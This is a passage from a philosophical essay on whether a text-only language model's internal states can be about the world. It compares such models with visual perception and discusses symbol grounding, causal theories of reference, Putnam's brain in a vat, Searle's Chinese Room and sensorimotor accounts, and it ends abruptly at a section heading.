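If someone thinks a text-only model's states are only about text because they are functions of its input, their argument overgeneralises, since it also applies to the visual system's depth estimate. But they might have another reason, for instance that no beaker has ever affected the model directly. A visual state needn't share that feature, so the reply that perception is also computed from its input doesn't work against that reason.

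A more cautious version of the objection treats the third premise as a claim about evidence. Suppose a neuroscientist reads the distance of a lamp off the activity in someone's visual cortex. The objector could say that this alone doesn't show that the person grasps anything, and that we believe the person does because of everything else we know about people. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of meaning. But the word "merely" then adds nothing to the objection, which now depends on the text-only model lacking this "everything else". The objector has to say what that includes and show that the model lacks it.

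### Stories, scenes and reports

The reply has trouble with the comparison to vision because a passage in Alchemy determines what every beaker holds, while a retinal image never determines what is in front of the eye. Any flat image fits many arrangements of objects in space, and comparing two images narrows the choice without reducing it to one. By the formula above, the disparity shrinks from 0.55 mm at 2 m to 0.074 mm at 15 m and 0.055 mm at 20 m. Goldhaber reports that a person who stays still, with no landmarks for comparison, can't tell a chair at 15 m from a larger one at 20 m. Distances straight ahead also look shorter than they are: 10 m looks like 9 m, 100 m like 79 m, and a kilometre like 710 m. The brain fills in each eye's blind spot by guessing from the surroundings, sometimes wrongly.

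Helmholtz saw no way to refute someone who said that life is a dream, since a sufficiently long and orderly dream could contain all the experiences of a waking life. He thought that belief in a material world was by far the simplest and most useful hypothesis, but still a hypothesis. On that view, even a lifetime of input doesn't strictly settle what the world is like.

An objector can use this against the parity reply. A perceptual state selects one of the many scenes that fit the input, so it can be wrong even when the brain has processed the input perfectly. That is why the depth estimate was said to be about more than the two images. But a network that tracks the beakers in a story can be wrong only by misreading the passage, for example by representing the second beaker as full when the passage makes it empty. If it reads the passage correctly, there is no real beaker for it to be wrong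 about.

This objection is a good one for purely made-up stories. The better comparison there is with a person reading the same instructions, who can also be wrong about the second beaker only by misreading. Nobody thinks that this person is thinking only about sentences. The objector will answer that the person has seen real beakers. That may well matter, but it concerns the reader's history, not whether the passage determines the answer.

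TextWorld is closer to vision, since the transcript doesn't always determine what is in a room. A network that predicts a refrigerator in the kitchen may have processed every word correctly and still be wrong about the game. The same is true of the hidden grids in Jin and Rinard's experiments, at least where the visible program and grids are consistent with more than one hidden grid.

Most of the parallel holds again when the text is about real things. Suppose a station notice says that the 9.15 leaves from platform 4, when it actually leaves from platform 6. A model that reads the notice correctly and represents the train as leaving from platform 4 is in the same position as the person looking at the stereogram. The same applies to what models learn in training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2, a family of language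 models, and recovered the positions of real places and the dates of real events. The same representation worked for cities and landmarks, and it was robust to changes in the wording of the prompt. This is a little like perceptual constancy, because the represented place stays where it is while the words change. If nearly every text put a certain town on the wrong bank of a river, a model that learned from those texts without error would put it there too.

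The parallel is still imperfect, because the observation function for text runs through people's minds. This makes it less reliable in some respects, since writers can lie or repeat each other's mistakes, while light reflects off a chair the same way whatever anyone believes about it. But people also report things that they couldn't see from where they stand.

A more serious problem is that a mismatch with the world counts as a mistake only if the state is about the world, and the two sides disagree about whether it is. Williams's example of the Polish capital showed that producing a widely repeated falsehood can count as success for a network trained only on prediction. The stereogram has the same weakness, because it illustrates that percepts are about distance but would not persuade someone who believed they are about retinal images. The parity reply doesn't need to persuade that person,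 since nearly everyone on both sides accepts that people see things and not their own retinas, but there is no such agreement about language models.

### Does perceiving start from an input at all?

Some psychologists and philosophers reject the first line of the reply. The American psychologist James J. Gibson thought the standard account of vision begins in the wrong place. In a memo called *"Information" in Visual Theory*, he located visual information in the light around an observer, not in nerve impulses. The observer only has to attend to this information, not interpret it. In another memo, *The Puzzle of the Retinal Image*, he conceded that the problem of how the brain interprets messages from points on the retina may be insoluble, and proposed starting from the pickup of information instead. Ordinary seeing is continuous exploration, in which the eyes adjust, the light reaching them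 changes, and they adjust again.

On this account, text is quite different from light because it is communication between a sender and a receiver, which Gibson said visual information does not involve.

He had a point about exploration. When someone moves 10 cm to the side, the direction of a lamp 2 m away changes by about 3 degrees, while the direction of a dot on a screen 1 m away changes by nearly 6. A person who is free to move would therefore soon notice that the stereogram is not a real scene. But a headset that tracks the head can redraw the pictures after each movement, so that the longer series of signals also fits the false scene. Exploring gives a perceiver more and much better input, but the nervous system still responds only to its input.

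*How direct is visual perception?* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1981) is the best-known criticism of Gibson, and it defends the mainstream view that perceiving requires inference. Gibson's followers still disagree. Favela and Chemero argue that if we think of perception as a creature's engagement with what its surroundings allow it to do, illusions no longer threaten the idea that we perceive the world directly. They may be right about what perceiving is, but the parity reply requires only that the same signals, arriving at the same nervous system over the same period, would leave it in the same state. Someone who refuses to describe perception in terms of images and inference can still accept that.

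Gibson's position even helps the reply in one respect. If the light around a moving observer contains enough information to specify the scene, then vision is more like the Alchemy passages than it seemed, because in both cases the input determines the state of the world. Gibson would hardly have concluded from this that people see only light.

Naive realists hold that seeing an oasis is a relation to the oasis itself, which is part of the experience. Many of them are disjunctivists, who deny that a genuine perception and a matching hallucination are experiences of a common kind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* explains. Burge argues that the proximality principle refutes disjunctivism. Suppose a traveller in the desert sees an oasis, and on another day sees a mirage that sends exactly the same pattern of light to the eyes. The principle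 implies that the traveller is in the same type of perceptual state on both days.

Goldhaber replies that disjunctivists can agree that the traveller is in a state on both days in which there appears to be an oasis, and that the days differ in what the traveller is in a position to know. This defends one kind of disjunctivism by conceding what the parity reply requires. Stricter naive realists would deny that the experience is the same on both days, but they can allow that the brain activity, which is what a probe reads, is the same.

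The philosopher John Campbell answers the parity reply more directly. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *Berkeley's Puzzle*, he argues that if sensations were only reliable signs of outside causes, they could not give us even an indirect understanding of those causes. His reasons are that we can't tell where a sensation came from by attending to it, that sensations don't match up one-to-one with causes, and that completely unconscious states could have the same causes. Campbell accepts something like the third premise of the input objection and applies it to perception as Helmholtz described it. He concludes that Helmholtz's description must be wrong, since people plainly understand what physical objects are.

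This is probably the best way to resist the parity reply, because it admits that the objection has consequences for perception and offers an account of perception that avoids them. But it has difficulty with the stereogram, because the viewer understands what it would be for a dot to be 2 m away even though there is no dot at that distance to be related to. Campbell could say that the viewer gained this understanding from earlier encounters with real things at real distances. But then meaning depends on a history of contact with things, and the complaint about text-only models should be that they have had no such contact, or only the wrong sort, rather than that their states are functions of text.

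### Inborn structure

Nativists have a different objection to the first line of the reply. They think that a percept owes as much to inborn structure as to input. In Helmholtz's day, they held that certain sensations automatically trigger inborn ideas of space. Helmholtz answered that experience would have to correct these ideas anyway, so it could just as well produce them. He cited people blind from an early age who gained their sight through an operation but could not tell a circle from a square by eye until they had touched them. He added that newborn babies need several days to learn which way to turn towards the breast. He admitted that many animals move confidently as soon as they hatch, and that almost nothing was known about how instinct guides them.

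The parity reply doesn't depend on whether Helmholtz was right about this. The first line holds the perceiver's nervous system constant, however it came to be that way. Inborn structure helps determine which function the brain computes, and the input determines that function's output on a particular occasion. In the depth formula, the 17 mm and the 65 mm could be inborn, but the 0.55 mm has to come from the eyes, so nobody could know from an inborn idea of space alone that this lamp is 2 m away.

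A nativist could still object that the two systems start out different. Goldhaber thinks it plausible that natural selection produced the assumptions that the visual system uses to settle ambiguous images. If so, a baby's visual system already reflects the world in which its ancestors survived, while a language model's random starting weights don't reflect the world at all. But the fair comparison is with the trained network. Goldstein and Levinstein liken training to natural selection because both keep whatever works, although mutations are random and training moves the weights directly towards smaller errors. Natural selection also favours animals that survive, whereas training favours accurate predictions of text.

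The objection also probably doesn't rest on the network's lack of inborn structure. Suppose an engineer set a network's starting weights by hand so that it had correct rules for pouring and mixing before it was trained on any text. Its representations of beaker states would then depend heavily on something other than text, but few people who found the input objection convincing would change their minds about the network for that reason.

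## Does causal contact separate the senses from text?

An objector can accept the parity reply, that perceivers and language models both compute their states from their input, and still think text is the wrong sort of input because of where it comes from. Light reaches the eye from the chair itself, whereas words about a chair reach a language model from a person, who may have seen a chair, read about one or made one up. On this view, only the perceiver has had any contact with chairs.

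Causal theories of representation hold that what a state is about depends on what it came from. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a photograph of one identical twin, which looks exactly like the other twin but is a picture only of the one who sat for it. If these theories are right, matching the world well isn't enough for meaning. Even a perfect map of Europe in a text-only model's vectors might not be about Europe. This objection doesn't obviously apply to people as well, because they have the causal contact it requires.

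### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the complaint its best-known form, the symbol grounding problem. A computer manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and people can interpret those symbols as being about horses or bank loans. Harnad asked how the symbols could mean anything without people to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to the thing it stands for, such as a horse.

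Harnad proposed tying some of the symbols to the senses. The system would store the shapes that objects project onto its sensors and learn which features horses share, so that it could recognise a horse. It could then learn other symbols from definitions. For example, a learner who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise the first zebra it saw.

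Harnad, in *Language writ large* (2025), distinguishes direct sensorimotor grounding, as with the horses, from indirect verbal grounding, as with the zebra. Grounding a word directly means being able to recognise and handle the things it refers to. Most words don't need this. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define every other word in a dictionary. A reader who already understands the right 1,000 words can learn every word whose definition uses only those words, then repeat the process with the longer list until they have learned the whole dictionary. A reader who starts with no words can't learn any this way, because every definition contains words.

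Harnad concludes that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". On his view, a text-only model has no words grounded in direct experience, however many definitions it has. A language model also learns how words go together across billions of sentences, and some people think this structure could settle what the words refer to. But Harnad's objection is that the model has no contact with the things the words refer to, and more text doesn't provide that contact.

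### What counts as contact

Philosophers have tried to define the causal relation more exactly. Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a state represents whatever it causally correlates with in the right conditions. If cats reliably produce a certain visual state in good light, that state represents a cat, even when a raccoon causes it on a dark night.

Fred Dretske (1981) used the notion of information. A signal r carries the information that p when

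P(p | r) = 1

given certain background conditions. A working thermometer that reads 21 °C carries the information that the air is at 21 °C, because it wouldn't give that reading at any other temperature. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske needed something else to explain mistakes. He held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. After that, the wrong thing can set the state off, and the result is an error.

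Jerry Fodor (1987) asked what a state is about when several things can set it off. A zebra sets off a person's concept of a zebra, and so would a mule with painted stripes. But the mule would do this only because zebras do, while zebras would still set off the concept even if painted mules didn't. Fodor argued that this one-way dependence makes the concept about zebras and not painted mules.

None of these definitions mentions light or sense organs, so a text-only model doesn't automatically fail them. When an honest and well-placed writer reports that a cat is on the mat, the report correlates with there being a cat on the mat. Honesty and a good view could be the right conditions for testimony, as good light is for sight. Dretske's demand for certainty is strict, but he also thought that information survives copying. Under his xerox principle, if A carries the information that B, and B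 carries the information that C, then A carries the information that C. This implies that an extra link between the cat and the model makes no difference, as long as every link is reliable.

Fodor's test poses more of a problem. Suppose a state in a trained model becomes active whenever a passage mentions a cat. Cats can affect this state only through words. If people began calling cats something else, the word "cat" would still activate the state, but cats no longer would. If the word stopped activating the state, cats would stop activating it too. The link with cats depends on the link with the word, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the state seems to be about the word.

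Vision has the same problem, because cats affect the visual system only through retinal images. A defender of Fodor could answer that no particular image matters. A cat's face at the window and a cat's tail under the sofa produce images that have little in common except that they come from cats. But "the tabby", "it purred" and the Spanish word "gato" also have little in common as strings of letters. A state that responded only to the letters of "cat" would fail the test, but one that responded to all of these expressions might pass. Whether a model has such a state depends on the particular model, and the fact that it receives only text doesn't settle the question in advance.

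### Putnam's machine and Putnam's brain

In *Brains in a vat*, the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam gives more vivid reasons to think that contact matters. He begins with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, and most people would agree that it hasn't drawn him.

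Putnam then imagines a machine that can chat about apples well enough to pass for a person, but has no cameras, microphones or limbs. English speakers follow "language entry rules", which take them from an experience of apples to a remark such as "I see an apple". They also follow exit rules, which take them from saying that they will buy some apples to buying them. The machine has neither kind of rule, and Putnam concludes that its conversation resembles talk about apples only in the way the ant's track resembles Churchill.

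In Putnam's thought experiment, a computer feeds a brain in a vat the same nerve signals that an ordinary brain would receive in a world with trees, so everything seems to it just as it seems to us. Putnam supposes that this arrangement came about by chance and that nobody in the brain's world has ever had anything to do with trees. He argues that the brain's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because nothing connects its use of the word with them. The word might refer instead to whatever in the computer's program produces the tree experiences. His argument relies on semantic externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* defines as the view that the meanings of a person's sentences, and the contents of their thoughts, depend on their external, causal environment.

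An ordinary brain and a brain in a vat could have the same wiring and receive the same signals throughout their lives. They would then compute the same states, yet only the ordinary brain would be thinking about trees. This strongly supports the claim that the source of the input matters.

However, the text-only model does better than the envatted brain by this standard. Trees played no part in producing the brain's input, but they played a large part in producing what people have written about trees. If trees had never existed, the training text, and therefore the model's weights, would have been different.

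Putnam considered a connection of this kind, because the people who programmed his machine had seen apples, but he thought it was too weak for reference. One of his reasons was that the same machine could conceivably have existed in a world without apples. That can't be enough to rule out reference, since the same human brain could conceivably have existed there too, as the brain-in-a-vat case shows. He put more weight on the fact that the machine would keep talking in the same way if all the apples disappeared. This is true of a model whose weights no longer change and which receives no news, but it is also true of a prisoner in solitary confinement, who would go on thinking about apples after they had died out, and would be wrong about them. A model that receives this week's newspapers as input is at least as sensitive to what happens to apples as a person who relies on the same newspapers.

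### Cats, storms and uranium

The simplest reply to the demand for causal contact is that language models have it indirectly. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, cats cause text about cats, and that text causes activity in the model.

A causal chain links the senses to the world, but another links text to the world through its writer. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that every effect carries information about its cause, so a causal link can't be enough for representation. The chain through the writer therefore shows only that the model is causally connected to cats, not that it represents them.

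Goldstein and Levinstein also use an example of Stampe's to argue that a thing needn't cause the state that represents it. A fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings a storm. The reading represents the storm, though the storm didn't cause it. Even if a barometer represents storms only because people use it to predict them, people's own thoughts provide similar cases. Someone who expects rain tomorrow is thinking about tomorrow's rain, which can't have caused the thought. A theory of contact that required a causal chain from the object itself would rule out thoughts about the future. It would also rule out thoughts about the imaginary beakers in Alchemy, for human readers as much as for networks.

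Testimony is a closer comparison. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been in direct contact with enriched uranium, yet their thoughts and statements about it are about uranium. They learned about it from other people, in a chain that goes back to people who had samples and instruments. A language model trained on the articles these people read is another link in that chain.

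If ten people pass on a fact in turn, each gets it right 95% of the time, and no mistake ever cancels another, the fact arrives intact only about 60% of the time. But many people write about the same things. If five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. Writers often copy each other, so their mistakes aren't fully independent. Still, passing through other minds makes information less reliable without cutting it off from the world. People can think about uranium, for example, even if they have only read about it in a newspaper.

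Harnad can accept this and point out that newspaper readers have direct contact with many other things. They have seen metals and felt heat, and they understand an article about uranium in those terms. He says the same about blind people who learn about colour from the sighted, and about Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. They understand what others tell them through their own ample direct experience of other things. So examples of testimony show that a particular word can have meaning without direct contact with what it refers to, but not that all of a system's words could.

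### Borrowing reference from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference requires much less than people usually assume. Suppose that Luke, a logic student, knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence he has read, that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though only Gödel fits what Luke believes. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano.

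Putnam makes a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and know nothing that distinguishes the two. If such a speaker points at an elm and calls it a beech, the remark is false, so "beech" must still refer to beeches when that person uses it. This is partly because speakers defer to experts and mean by "beech" whatever tree the experts mean by it.

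Suppose that a language model trained on the sentence that Luke read produces the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's word refers to Peano if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. In that case, its lack of experience matters no more than Luke's. They consider whether membership requires an intention to use words as others do. A small child can have such an intention without being able to describe it, so the standard can't be very high. But they leave open whether language models meet it, and they don't claim to have proved that the models' words refer.

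Their argument about what reference doesn't require is convincing, but it is less useful for judging a world model because it concerns the words a system produces, not its internal states. The name "Peano" in a library book refers to Peano, but the book has no internal states that track anything. A model's output could borrow reference in the same way even if the states that produced it were about nothing.

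Luke also knows what a person is and what a proof is, so Harnad's answer about testimony applies to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen's last example is meant to remove this background knowledge. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange fairly normal messages, including "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the community and that his words refer.

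Many people would probably say so, but the example is imperfect. Izzy has some direct contact with the world, because he sees the screen. He also has a human brain, and readers may be giving him credit for being human. Harnad would presumably doubt that Izzy could ever learn to use the screen.

### Is the meaning second-hand?

Even if the causal chain can pass through other minds, the meaning of a model's states might still be second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that this objection confuses how a state got its meaning with whether it has any. They ask whether a model's states mean something without anyone to interpret them. A person's thoughts about uranium do, even though that person depended on others to acquire them. But in a 2026 post on the philosophy site Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that language models depend completely on other people's contact with the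 world, which they call a substantial difference from the biological case.

Harnad's regress argument shows that someone must have direct contact, but not that every user of the words must, so it doesn't show that the difference is fatal. Similarly, all borrowed money originally comes from somebody who didn't borrow it, but people can spend it without having any of their own.

Harnad, though, wants words to mean something to the system that uses them, which is closer to understanding than to reference. The comparison with money fails for understanding, because a borrower doesn't need to understand where the money came from, while a reader needs to understand a good deal before a report can teach them anything. So the contact objection is weak as a claim about reference but stronger as a claim about understanding, because everyone in the standard examples of testimony already has direct contact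 with something.

### Contact with a purpose

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that grounding requires more than a causal chain. In the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions: a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

The second condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because information about edges helped animals find food. When an illusion makes these cells fire where there is no edge, they fail to do what evolution selected them for, so they misrepresent the scene. Teleosemantics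 also explains why a model's states needn't be about keyboards, since training doesn't reward a state for tracking keyboards.

A text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who write its training text. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, point to further training on human ratings. Judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one. Training therefore keeps states that carry information about the facts, because those states help the model give true answers.

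More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone can be enough in limited domains such as board games. Possible descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network that infers the situation and predicts from it needs far less capacity than one that memorises the descriptions.

Suppose an untrained model's random starting weights happened to be exactly the same as a trained model's. The two models would compute the same function and give the same answer to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states are about anything, because the other model has no history of learning. They therefore agree with the objector that where a system came from matters more than which function it computes, but on their account a text-only model can have the right sort of history.

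The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that human ratings are a marginal addition to training. Models are already impressive without them, so it would be odd if adding them gave models meaning they otherwise lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaningful states are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states that are about things, while a much more capable system might have none.

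That reply seems right, but judges reward what they believe to be accurate. If they all share a false belief, training will favour the states that lead the model to repeat it, so one could say that those states have the function of tracking the judges' opinions. Biology has a version of the same problem. Goldstein and Levinstein describe toads with perceptual states that evolved because they helped the toads to catch flies, but that respond to anything small, dark and moving. It isn't obvious whether those states are about flies or about small dark things, but nobody concludes from this that they are about nothing outside the toad.

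Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog post, worried instead that the internal states of ordinary machine controllers seem to satisfy the theory too, because engineers tune the controllers until those states guide the machine successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this. They say repeatedly that a grounded state doesn't imply understanding or a mind, and edge-detecting cells don't understand edges. But their conclusion is then much more modest than "language models know what they are talking about".

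Harnad rejects the argument because he thinks it changes the subject. He holds that what matters is the ability to recognise and handle the things words refer to, and that no language model has it. The argument's proponents object that his 1990 solution only links words to stored sensory patterns, without explaining how those patterns get their meaning. This isn't quite fair to his later statements, which link words to things in the world. Someone who can sort apples from oranges is responding to fruit, not just to stored pictures of it. But this doesn't explain why the state that guides the sorting is about apples rather than a certain look. One possible explanation is the state's selection history.

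### Networks with cameras

We can test what the objector cares about by considering a network that receives images from a camera. Its states are functions of its input history in the same sense as a text-only model's, so adding a camera would not help if that were the problem. But a camera could solve the problem if what a text-only model lacks is causal contact with objects, because the light that forms an image of a chair comes from the chair.

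Goldstein and Levinstein call the sensory challenge "fragile" because systems that take in both pictures and words can place a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" in the same vector space, using the same general design as text-only models. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 post that language models have become more multimodal, meaning they handle other kinds of data besides text. An objection that applies only to text-only models therefore applies to fewer and fewer of the leading systems. More importantly, an objector who exempts networks that receive camera input gives up the third premise of the input objection, since a world state recovered from such a network would also be a function of its input.

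Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They say images aren't necessary because text-only models can meet both of their conditions. To argue that images aren't sufficient, they use the example of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on photographs and captions. At each training step, CLIP turns a batch of photographs and their captions into vectors and compares every photograph with every caption. A batch of four pairs gives 16 comparisons, and training makes the four true pairs more similar and the 12 false pairs less similar. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this is enough for grounding, because the training only requires CLIP to match pictures with captions and doesn't clearly select for states that track the world.

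This seems too hard on CLIP. A photograph usually has a caption about a dog on a beach because there was a dog on a beach, and recognising dogs is a good way to match the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a text-only network may come to represent a game board as a means of predicting moves, so it is hard to see why CLIP couldn't come to represent dogs as a means of matching captions to photographs. Their point is more persuasive for systems in which engineers attach an image network to an already trained language model and train only the connection between them. The images then play no part in shaping the language model's own states, so any grounding those states have must come from its earlier training.

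Harnad answers that it is unclear how many senses, or what kind of body, direct grounding requires. He would take seriously a robot that could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to, but not a system that only processes symbols for someone else to interpret. A network that can tell dogs from cats in new photographs meets part of his requirement, because it can recognise things but can't handle them.

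A system can also have causal contact with the world through text alone. A weather station can print the time, temperature and wind speed every hour. A network that learns to predict the next line receives only text, but that text records the weather without a person having to describe it. People chose the station's reporting format, just as engineers chose how a camera turns light into numbers. The table compares these cases, with trees or the weather as the object of contact.

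| System | Input | Does the thing help to cause the input? | Does its description pass through other minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person looking at a tree | Light | Yes | No |
| Putnam's envatted brain | Nerve signals from a computer | No | No |
| Model trained on people's writing about trees | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Model trained on weather station records | Text | Yes | No |
| Network trained on photographs of trees | Numbers from a camera | Yes | No, though people choose what to photograph |

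Causal contact therefore can't separate the senses from text in general. At most, it can separate input that people have composed from input that comes straight from an instrument or a sense organ. That difference is a good reason to expect ordinary training text to leave out things that nobody thought to write down. But the absence of other minds from the causal chain doesn't guarantee reference. Putnam's brain in a vat has no other minds in its chain, and he thought it could not refer to trees at all.

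### Searle's answer about the camera

The philosopher John Searle would have applied his Chinese Room argument to camera-fed networks too. *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (Gubelmann, 2024) summarises the thought experiment, which dates from 1980. Searle sits in a room with detailed rule-books and follows them to write sensible answers to questions in Chinese, although he doesn't understand the language. He concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.

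According to the robot reply, the program lacks a connection to the world, so it should control a robot with a camera. Searle answered that he could do the robot's processing too. Some of the symbols that reach him would now come from the camera, and some that he sends out would move the robot's limbs, but he wouldn't know this, because to him they would just be more symbols.

If this argument works against cameras, it seems to work against eyes too. The brain receives electrical impulses, not trees. A clerk who sat behind the retina and sorted those impulses by rule would know no more about trees than Searle knows about Chinese, but we don't conclude from this that the person with that brain can't see trees.

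Searle explained the exception by saying that brains have biological powers to produce understanding, which a program doesn't acquire just by running. He may be right, but this explanation is about what a system is made of, not its input. On his account, text-only models and camera-fed networks both lack understanding, and so would a computer that received exactly the signals that travel along a human optic nerve. Someone who accepts this account doesn't need to claim that text is a worse input than light.

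Harnad thinks that Searle's argument succeeds against a chatbot but fails against a sensing robot. A program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can carry out every step of a chatbot's program himself and report that he understands nothing. But the robot also turns light into signals, which is a physical process and not a step in a program. Searle would therefore do only part of the robot's work, and the robot could understand even though he doesn't.

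This is a good answer to Searle, but it shows only that his thought experiment can't rule out understanding in a system with sensors, not that the sensors supply any. In a camera-fed network, everything after the sensor is computation, which Searle could in principle do by hand. And if sensing were enough for understanding, engineers could add it to a text-only model by feeding the model printed pages through a scanner. Its input would then begin with light falling on a sensor, but it would still receive only print.

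Gubelmann goes further and argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. In this account, the problem arose from a theory of mind in which thinking consists of operations on inner symbols that each need their own meaning. Gubelmann instead explains the meaning of words by a community's norms for using them correctly. Whether a word has meaning would then not depend on contact with its referent. But the norms for "apple" include not using it for the oranges on the table, and a speaker who can't perceive the table can follow that norm only with help from someone who can.

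## Do action and a body separate perceivers from readers?

Putnam's machine could chat about apples but could neither see nor buy one, and Harnad asked for a robot that could handle things as well as recognise them. A camera alone wouldn't have satisfied either of them. Perceivers move, and their movements change what they sense next. Someone who can't tell whether there is a cup behind the teapot can lean over and look. A network in training receives whatever passage comes next, and nothing it does changes that passage or the situation it describes. An objector can therefore accept the parity reply and still hold that only perceivers can seek out the input they need.

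### Seeing as a way of acting

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, give the best-known version of the idea that perception is a kind of action. They propose that seeing is a way of exploring the environment. On their account, a person sees by having mastered "sensorimotor contingencies", the regularities that link movements to changes in sensation. Many other theories hold that the brain builds an internal picture of the scene, and that activity in this picture produces the experience of seeing. O'Regan and Noë object that this leaves the experience unexplained.

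On the sensorimotor account, seeing differs from touching because the two follow different rules for how sensations change with movement, not because the signals arrive in different parts of the brain. In vision, moving from 2 m to 1 m away from a mug 10 cm tall roughly doubles its image, from about 2.9 to 5.7 degrees of the visual field. Turning the eyes to the right moves the image to the left, and closing them removes it. For touch, Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, gives the example of a soft sponge and a clod of dry clay, which produce quite different sensations when a hand squeezes them.

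If this is right, the parity reply has a problem, because it compares a state of a network with a state of a visual system, and O'Regan and Noë deny that any internal state amounts to seeing. However, they were explaining conscious experience, whereas the input objection concerns whether a state that tracks a beaker has anything to do with the beaker. A person who has mastered these regularities must also differ internally from someone who hasn't, so we can still ask what that difference is a function of.

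### The loop

Let s be the state of the world, x the perceiver's input, z the perceiver's internal state and a an action, with a subscript for the time step. As before, α is the observation function. Four equations describe the loop:

x_t = α(s_t)

z_t = f(x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, …, a_(t−1), x_t)

a_t = π(z_t)

s_(t+1) = T(s_t, a_t)

The function π maps the input history to an action, and T gives the effect of that action on the world, which here includes the position of the perceiver's head. In the teapot example, x_1 is a view of the teapot and a_1 is leaning over. This moves the head, so the world is now in state s_2, and the new view, x_2, includes the handle of a cup. The next input therefore depends on the action, through the state of the world. For a text-only model in training, the last two equations are missing.

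The perceiver's internal state is still a function of its history of inputs and actions. If the internal state fully determines each action, the function needs only the inputs. The first action depends only on z_1, which depends only on x_1, so z_2 depends only on x_1 and x_2, and the same substitution works at every later step. If chance also affects the choice of actions, the function must include the actions as well.

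The first premise of the input objection therefore still applies to perceivers who act. If being a function of one's history were enough to rule out a grasp of meaning, leaning over to look wouldn't help. An objector who thinks it does help has to drop the third premise and explain what action adds.

Suppose a machine replayed to someone's nerves every signal they received on a walk last week, including the signals from their muscles and joints. If they started in the same state and made the same choices, their nervous system would go through the same states as before. The walk and the replay differ in what would happen if the person chose differently. Turning left on the walk would have changed the view, whereas trying to turn left during the replay would not change the signals.

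### What a light switch can reveal

That difference matters because people often can't tell what causes what just by watching. Suppose someone watches a neighbour's house for 100 evenings and notes whether the porch light and the hall light are on, without seeing which comes on first. The wiring is old and unreliable. The porch light may trigger the hall light, which is on 80% of the time when the porch light is on and 20% when it is off. The hall light may instead trigger the porch light, with the same percentages. Or a hidden timer may control both, with each light matching the timer about 89% of the time.

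| Evenings out of 100 | Porch triggers hall | Hall triggers porch | Timer drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lights on | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the porch light on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the hall light on | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither on | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hall light on, when someone forces the porch light on every evening | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Porch light on, when someone forces the hall light on every evening | 50 | 80 | 50 |

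The first four rows are the same in all three columns, so watching from the window for another thousand evenings wouldn't help tell the arrangements apart. Forcing the porch light on, whatever normally controls it, distinguishes the first arrangement from the other two, and forcing the hall light on distinguishes those two from each other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation separates observing a light from setting it. P(hall | porch) is the chance that the hall light is on given that the porch light is on, and it is 0.8 in all three columns. P(hall | do(porch)) is the chance that the hall light is on given that somebody has turned the porch light on, and it is 0.8 for the first arrangement and 0.5 for the other two.

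A network trained to predict the watcher's log would settle on 0.8, which would be correct for every further evening of watching. If the network then controlled the switch, and the hall light was really the trigger, it would still predict 0.8 when the correct value was 0.5, because it would wrongly treat the effect of its own action as evidence about the house.

But the learner doesn't have to operate the switch. The neighbour could force the porch light on for 100 evenings and write down that the hall light was on for 49 of them. Anyone who understood the note could almost rule out the first arrangement. The learner needs to know that someone set the light rather than found it on. Perceivers get this information about their own movements with almost no effort. According to an influential model that the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published in 1950, the nervous system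 keeps a copy of each command to the muscles and uses it to work out which changes in sensation the movement should cause.

It is therefore an experimental question whether perceivers need to act, or only need the information that acting usually provides.

### Kittens in a carousel

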